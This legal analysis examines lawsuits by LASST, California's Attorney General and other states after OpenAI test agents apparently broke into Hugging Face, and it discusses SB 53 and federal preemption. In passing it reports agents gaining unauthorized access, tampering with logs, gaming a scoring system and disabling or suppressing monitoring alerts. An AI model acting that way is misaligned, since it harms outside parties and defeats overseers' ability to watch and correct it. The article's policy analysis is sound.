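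The deception claim is new. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, while it was ignoring its own policies. OpenAI has acknowledged that its software for monitoring agents' reasoning was not running on the ExploitGym tests, which helps his case. OpenAI could respond that a general promise of "robust" safeguards is too vague to mislead anyone, so Bonta's case will be stronger if he can point to specific statements.

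This claim also avoids a weakness in the attorneys general's joint summer letter, in which they tried to apply consumer protection law to a prototype that no consumer had used. Customers did use OpenAI's other products, and some may have trusted the company because of what it told them about its testing.

### The money at stake

Bonta wants an injunction, an order that OpenAI end the nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the penalties would apply to each defendant found responsible and that Bonta also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organizations lost.

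The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 each for OpenAI's company and foundation. If a judge instead counted each person OpenAI misled, the maximum for a million people would be $2.5 billion per defendant. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted individual deceptive communications. The deception claim is therefore probably the most expensive one for OpenAI, although the hack received more news coverage.

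Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. That amount would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI earned nothing directly from a prototype it never sold, and Bonta would have to work out how much of the company's income came from customers who believed its assurances.

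An order to end the nuisance could also cost OpenAI money. In the lead paint case, the court made the companies pay into a fund for removing paint from homes. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) opens with the complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A judge who agreed could order OpenAI to pay for other organizations' defenses, similar to the $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested in July.

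### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since the hack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, because the nonprofits allege that Anthropic's models also took unauthorized actions, and Bonta has not sued Anthropic over them. But a business usually cannot escape liability by showing that its competitors did something similar, and the other labs' agents did not break into Hugging Face.

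The reply may help Bonta. If every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it and to monitor its tests. Pusateri's statement also does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people. OpenAI can't make the same objection to the November suit, in which it is one of five developers.

### What the Attorney General can do that LASST cannot

Unlike LASST, Bonta does not have to show an injury, so OpenAI cannot get his case dismissed for lack of standing, as it might with LASST's.

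Bonta could also demand information before he sued, while LASST had to write its complaint from published reports. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he announced a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September.

The subpoena seems to have produced less than Bonta wanted. He says OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Now that he has sued, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce more, and so can LASST if its case survives. But OpenAI resisted the state's chief law enforcement officer, so it will probably not volunteer more to LASST, a small nonprofit.

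Deception law also treats the nonprofits and California differently. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff who sues over a misleading statement must have relied on it. LASST would struggle to claim that it believed OpenAI's promises about safety, because it spent much of 2025 arguing that nobody should believe them. Bonta only has to show that the statements were likely to mislead the public.

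Bonta would also have an easier time getting a provisional injunction. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a government is likely to win a case under a law that provides for injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome this presumption only by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. Private plaintiffs get no such presumption, and unlike the state, they must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the judge later decides the order was a mistake. If the nonprofits asked for a provisional halt to development at five of the world's largest AI companies, the bond could be far more than they could afford.

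Unlike LASST, the Attorney General can also collect penalties and, under a 2023 California law, seek the profits a business made through unfair competition.

### Whether the state's suit helps LASST or replaces it

Bonta's suit makes LASST's less necessary. Both suits are in the same court, concern the same hack, name the same two defendants, and seek an injunction under the UCL. OpenAI could ask the judge to pause LASST's case until the state's is over. If Bonta won an order requiring proper monitoring of OpenAI's tests, a judge might see little reason to also grant the order LASST seeks against knowing break-ins.

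A settlement could be an even bigger problem for LASST. After state agencies settled a dispute over beach access, an appeals court held in *Citizens for Open Access to Sand and Tide v. Seadrift Association* (1998) that a private group could not sue again over the same public right. LASST wants an injunction to protect the public, so OpenAI could argue that a deal with Bonta had settled the matter for everyone. Suing first would not help LASST much if the state's case finished first. Pusateri's offer to work with Bonta's office suggests OpenAI would be open to such a deal.

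Until then, the state's case should improve LASST's evidence. LASST needs to show that break-ins are likely to happen again, and OpenAI's new precautions are its main obstacle. According to Boone, Bonta notes in his complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. If so, the precautions OpenAI adopted in the summer may not be enough to prevent more break-ins. The most sensible order LASST could ask for would require OpenAI to keep its monitoring in place, but the order would also have to ensure that the agents could not disable it.

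Bonta's work on what OpenAI knew might also help LASST. If a court in the state's case found that OpenAI's staff knew their agents were attacking outsiders, OpenAI probably could not dispute this again in LASST's case. If Bonta lost on that point, LASST could argue that it should still be able to litigate it because it was not a party to his case.

LASST's suit may be the only one of the two that raises the question of whether a developer violates the hacking law when its agents break into someone's computer. The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the UCL and the nuisance statute, and news reports of his case do not mention the hacking law. Whitmer wanted a court to answer that question, but Bonta could win everything he has asked for without a court deciding it.

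### Florida's request and the eight states

Florida is seeking an order broader than LASST's but narrower than the halt the nonprofits want. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming young users. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Tuoi Tre News.

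OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. That makes Florida's request seem less urgent, but the reply does not oblige OpenAI to wait for an outsider's approval. Uthmeier also has to explain why a suit that began with ChatGPT's effects on its users should lead to an order about models nobody is using yet.

A judge would find it easier to order outside oversight than a ban, because OpenAI could comply and continue its research. Oversight would also address the cause of the Hugging Face hack more directly than LASST's order would, since an outside reviewer might have objected when OpenAI restarted the tests in July.

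Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No developer can currently guarantee alignment, so if "ensure" means anything close to a guarantee, the order would be nearly as strict as the ban on self-improvement that the nonprofits want. The states' request makes the nonprofits' demand less unusual, though no judge seems to have granted anything like it.

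### Where the cases stood in December

Neither of LASST's cases seems to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. The published copies of LASST's November complaint and Bonta's complaint have a blank where the case number should be, which is normal for copies made before the court accepted the filing. Press reports of the two LASST cases give no case number or judge.

OpenAI's only reported response to the September suit is its public statement that the case has no merit. Bot Mutiny found that no defendant had responded in court to the November suit by the day after it was filed.

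The lack of activity does not mean much yet. In California, a plaintiff generally has 60 days to serve a complaint (formally deliver it to the defendant), and the defendant then has 30 days to respond. If LASST used all of its time, OpenAI's response to the September suit would be due around 28 December, and the responses to the November suit around 10 February 2027. Defendants who plan to file a demurrer can often get another month.

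There is no report of a move to combine the three cases. Because all of them are in San Francisco, a judge there could handle them together without the statewide procedure for coordinating cases from different counties. LASST's September suit and Bonta's suit are the most obvious two to combine, and OpenAI might want one judge for both to avoid two sets of orders about the same tests. The nonprofits' November suit is less suited to being combined with them, and Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX have strong reason to keep their case separate from the evidence about Hugging Face.

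No one has reported an attempt to move either LASST case to federal court. The November suit would be as hard for the developers to move as the September one would be for OpenAI, because the nonprofits rely on state law and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. The developers may argue that federal law overrides the nonprofits' claims, but they would normally have to raise that defense in state court. Bonta's suit would be at least as hard to move, because a state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI cannot rely on the rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states.

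## The argument over using existing state law against AI developers

LASST, the four nonprofits and California's Attorney General are all asking judges to apply laws written long before AI agents existed. The hacking law, for example, has had roughly its present form since 1987. Some lawyers and policy groups think old laws are the right way to deal with AI developers, at least for now. Others expect that using old laws this way will produce bad rules or make companies less open about their mistakes. Most were writing about suits against AI developers in general, not LASST's.

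### Why LASST goes to court

Whitmer told Lotz that the September suit aims to tie harm to a responsible person or company, and also to block development practices that let agents autonomously harm outsiders.

Whitmer was promoting this approach before the hack that led to the lawsuit. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard about using the courts to hold AI labs accountable. The announcement, Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), calls LASST "the first impact-litigation nonprofit" dedicated to the safe development of AI. Impact litigation means choosing cases for the rules they might establish as well as for what the client might win. The announcement also mentions that Whitmer had recently written an amicus brief in one of the first lawsuits over the spread of AI agents.

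Winning at trial would give Whitmer only part of what he wants, because a ruling by the San Francisco Superior Court does not bind other judges. To establish a rule for the whole industry in California, LASST would need a published decision from an appeals court. A settlement, or an early victory that OpenAI chose not to appeal, would not produce one.

LASST's legal work also involves new AI laws. In July 2026, LASST announced that it and a coalition had filed a brief defending AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. Musk's company xAI was asking a federal appeals court to strike down the law. LASST's own suit against OpenAI relies on another new AI law, the ban on the autonomy defense.

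Some skeptics of AI regulation also prefer older laws. The International Center for Law & Economics advised the White House's science office to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while the government gathers evidence about AI. It argued that this approach leaves room to regulate later, whereas a premature mandate may impose irreversible costs. Dickinson (2026) similarly warned in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a new technology tend to replace long-standing principles with "bespoke but brittle rules."

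This reasoning supports the September suit much better than the November one. A law against breaking into computers is a long-standing principle, and LASST is asking a judge to apply it to a break-in. An order to stop developing more capable models would be at least as drastic as the mandates ICLE opposes.

### What SB 53 offers instead

California also has a law written for companies like OpenAI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as the ban on the autonomy defense. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

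Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur one by:

- failing to publish or submit a required document
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow its own framework

SB 53 is mostly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nothing published about the Hugging Face hack suggests harm on that scale. The law does not list breaking into another company's servers as a critical safety incident, and losing control of a model counts as one only if someone is hurt or killed.

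The incident might also fit another SB 53 category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs and trick the scoring system. The law makes an exception for tests designed to produce such deception, but ExploitGym was a test of hacking. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to tell the state. LASST could not use a public records request to check whether it did, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

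The Attorney General might also have a case if OpenAI broke its own framework, which has to cover risks from using models inside the company. LASST could not collect a penalty for that, but it could try to borrow SB 53 through the UCL and ask for an injunction, since the law reserves only the penalty for the Attorney General. OpenAI would answer that legislators wanted a single enforcer. LASST seems not to have tried this, and the hacking law fits its facts better.

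Unlike the older laws, SB 53 requires developers to plan for dangers before anyone is harmed and protects employees who report them. But it depends heavily on what companies choose to write down and report. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration* contrasts the self-reporting in California's and New York's laws with an Illinois bill that requires independent checks. Under the UCL, an outsider who has lost money or property can sue without waiting for a report or for the Attorney General to act.

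### Whether judges should make AI policy

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without deep technical expertise could "shape AI development in unintended ways." The warning is about AI liability in general, and it applies much more to one of LASST's two cases than to the other.

The judge in the September suit mainly has to decide who caused a break-in and what a company's staff knew about it. Judges regularly decide such questions in fraud cases, and OpenAI has already published much of the technical explanation.

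The judge in the November suit may have to decide whether the next generation of models is too dangerous to build. Experts who have worked on AI for decades disagree about that, and a judge with no background in the subject would have to choose between the experts each side hired. The order would govern much of the industry, although the judge would have heard only from the parties and anyone allowed to file a brief. A legislature could hold hearings, consult developers the nonprofits did not sue, and amend its rules if they turned out badly.

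The usual reply is that legislators have been slow. An article in Lawfare argues that regulating the most advanced AI properly will probably require an act of Congress, but that the threat of judgments and costly settlements can push companies toward safer practices in the meantime. This article, too, is about lawsuits in general, and it focuses on suits for compensation. LASST is not seeking damages, so its suit creates less of that pressure than California's request for penalties does or a claim by Hugging Face would.

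The argument about legislative delay is also weaker for California than for Congress. California passed SB 53 and AB 316 in 2025, so a judge there would already have some relevant legislation to work with. But neither law specifies how developers should contain an agent during a hacking test, and the July hack showed that containment matters.

### Whether consumer law suits AI research

TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues in *DOJ RFI on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects* (2025), a filing with the US Justice Department, that state consumer protection laws would unduly burden AI services because states interpret them inconsistently. TechFreedom agrees that consumer law should treat AI like any other technology, but objects to having many different versions of that law.

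October's lawsuits give this some support. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel. Even within California, courts use several tests for an unfair practice, and OpenAI could win under one and lose under another.

Inconsistency among state laws matters less for LASST's hacking claim. Every state has some law against unauthorized computer access, and a company can comply with all of them by not accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI can more reasonably object to the unfairness claim, because nobody could have looked up in advance how much monitoring a hacking test needed to be "fair."

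TechFreedom's proposed solution goes further than its objection. In *States Shouldn't Diverge from Modern FTC Case Law, Especially on AI*, TechFreedom's Berin Szóka calls on Congress to override state laws as they apply to AI and let state attorneys general enforce federal consumer law instead. Private groups like LASST would have no role. That would make the law more uniform, but LASST was the only private plaintiff to sue over the Hugging Face hack, and the state did not sue until seven weeks after the hack.

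The privacy nonprofit EPIC takes the opposite view in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, writing that "No law has an AI exemption." EPIC was defending Florida's suit over ChatGPT, which millions of consumers use. Applying the same kind of law to a research test with no customers goes further, but the UCL covers such a test fairly easily because OpenAI tests models as part of its business.

AB 316 also suggests that California's legislators expected people to use ordinary law against AI developers. They removed one defense from existing kinds of lawsuit and did not create a new right to sue. Removing a defense would make little sense if they thought those lawsuits were unsuitable for AI.

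### Whether lawsuits discourage disclosure

LASST built its complaint largely from information OpenAI chose to publish. The eight states that sued in October also cite OpenAI's admissions about the hack, according to Bernard and Hendrix, and Iowa added a separate claim over the way OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Other developers may conclude that OpenAI should have published less.

The legal scholar Ramakrishnan makes the general version of this objection in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort liability (liability for wrongfully harming someone) to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and thinks neither judges nor legislators can fully solve this by changing the liability rules.

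LASST's hacking claim may discourage disclosure more than an ordinary negligence claim would, because it depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. After reading the complaint, a cautious company lawyer might advise publishing what the agents did but not which employees had seen the warnings. The lawyer might even advise against trying too hard to find out who had seen them.

OpenAI could not have hidden the whole incident, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. Victims of future hacks will often be able to announce and investigate them too. But Hugging Face could not have told the public about the June alert, which happened entirely inside OpenAI and is some of LASST's most useful evidence.

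California's rules of evidence offer OpenAI a little protection. Under section 1151 of the Evidence Code, a plaintiff cannot prove that a company was at fault for an event by citing precautions it took afterward, such as security improvements. The rule does not generally protect a report on what went wrong.

Ramakrishnan's own proposal for negligence cases would reduce the problem somewhat. Ramakrishnan would let a case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model did something very like a crime or an intentional tort. The Hugging Face hack seems a good example. In such cases, a plaintiff would need less of the company's internal history, so the company would gain less by withholding it. But LASST could not use this approach to prove *knowledge* under the hacking law.

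A duty to report is a more direct solution because it penalizes silence too. SB 53 has one, but it would miss many hacks that hurt nobody. A House draft from June 2026 would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a federal AI center, and only 24 hours if it put people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, violations of the draft's transparency rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The UCL has nothing comparable, and on this point a law written for AI is clearly better than LASST's approach.

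### What federal law could override now

Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when the two conflict or when Congress says so. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws "regulating" AI, but removed it from a budget bill that June. A Senate Commerce Committee paper, apparently about that moratorium, warned that the word "regulating" could cover even injury claims under general laws. A moratorium with that wording might therefore have stopped a suit like LASST's.

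OpenAI has already used a constitutional defense in Tamlyn Hunt's Hawaii suit over its safety commitments. According to MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025), Hunt answered that Congress preserved the states' authority over AI when it passed the budget bill. This seems right in that a moratorium Congress dropped does not override state law. But courts are wary of reading much into what Congress decided not to enact, and a federal statute could not by itself settle every constitutional objection.

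OpenAI could also argue that one state should not control research that affects the whole country. The US Supreme Court made that argument difficult in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. California's hacking law treats local and out-of-state companies alike, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

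The Federal Trade Commission has tried to discourage state regulation with a policy statement. EPIC (2026) objected in July that the statement wrongly suggests companies could violate federal consumer law by obeying state AI laws, and that the commission has no power to override those laws with a policy statement. Even if the commission is right, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI deceives consumers by obeying state laws against hacking.

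### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals to override state AI laws. Bills still pending when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican of California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat of Massachusetts) released the June draft. It would ban state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill based partly on that draft (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk summarizes the bill's effect on the states.

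Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which includes preemption rules (National Law Review). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models.

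| Proposal | State laws it would override | State laws it would leave in force |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Laws specifically about developing AI models, for three years | General laws, common-law remedies, and laws on using or deploying AI |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws that do not target developers, and laws on the use of AI |
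| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Laws on how leading developers manage catastrophic risk, and most laws on digital replicas | General laws, including common law |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | State AI laws | Not public in September |

### Whether the bills would reach LASST's cases

The UCL applies to businesses of every kind, and the hacking law applies to anyone who breaks into a computer. Both look like general laws, which the first three proposals would leave in force. SB 53 is much more vulnerable to preemption. Bullock (2025) concludes in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that a court would probably not consider it a general law, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies.

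Bullock also warns that experts do not agree on what "generally applicable" means. For example, it is unclear how a court would treat an old law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies. The hacking law should pass even a strict test, because it applies to OpenAI in the same way as to a person who uses a stolen password.

The November suit would be more vulnerable. The nonprofits also rely on general laws, but they want an order that would directly control AI development. A developer could argue that public nuisance law becomes a law on AI development when a judge uses it to issue such an order. But the House draft seems to concern what a state's law targets, not what a plaintiff requests, so the nonprofits would probably have the better reading of it.

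They could still lose because of a conflict with federal rules. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag, even though the federal car safety law expressly preserved common-law claims. Federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, and the lawsuit would have taken that choice away. If Congress let a federal agency decide which models are safe enough to release, developers could argue that a San Francisco judge may not forbid a model the agency has allowed. LASST's proposed order against hacking would rarely create such a conflict, since no federal agency is likely to permit OpenAI to break into other companies.

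The ban on the autonomy defense is the part of the September suit most at risk from federal law, because it applies only to AI. The House draft might leave the ban in place because it governs lawsuits over harm, not how companies develop models, but a law overriding all state AI laws might remove it. LASST could continue the suit without the ban.

TechFreedom's proposal would be much worse for LASST than losing that ban, because it would stop private groups from using the UCL against AI developers at all. None of the first three proposals in the table goes that far.
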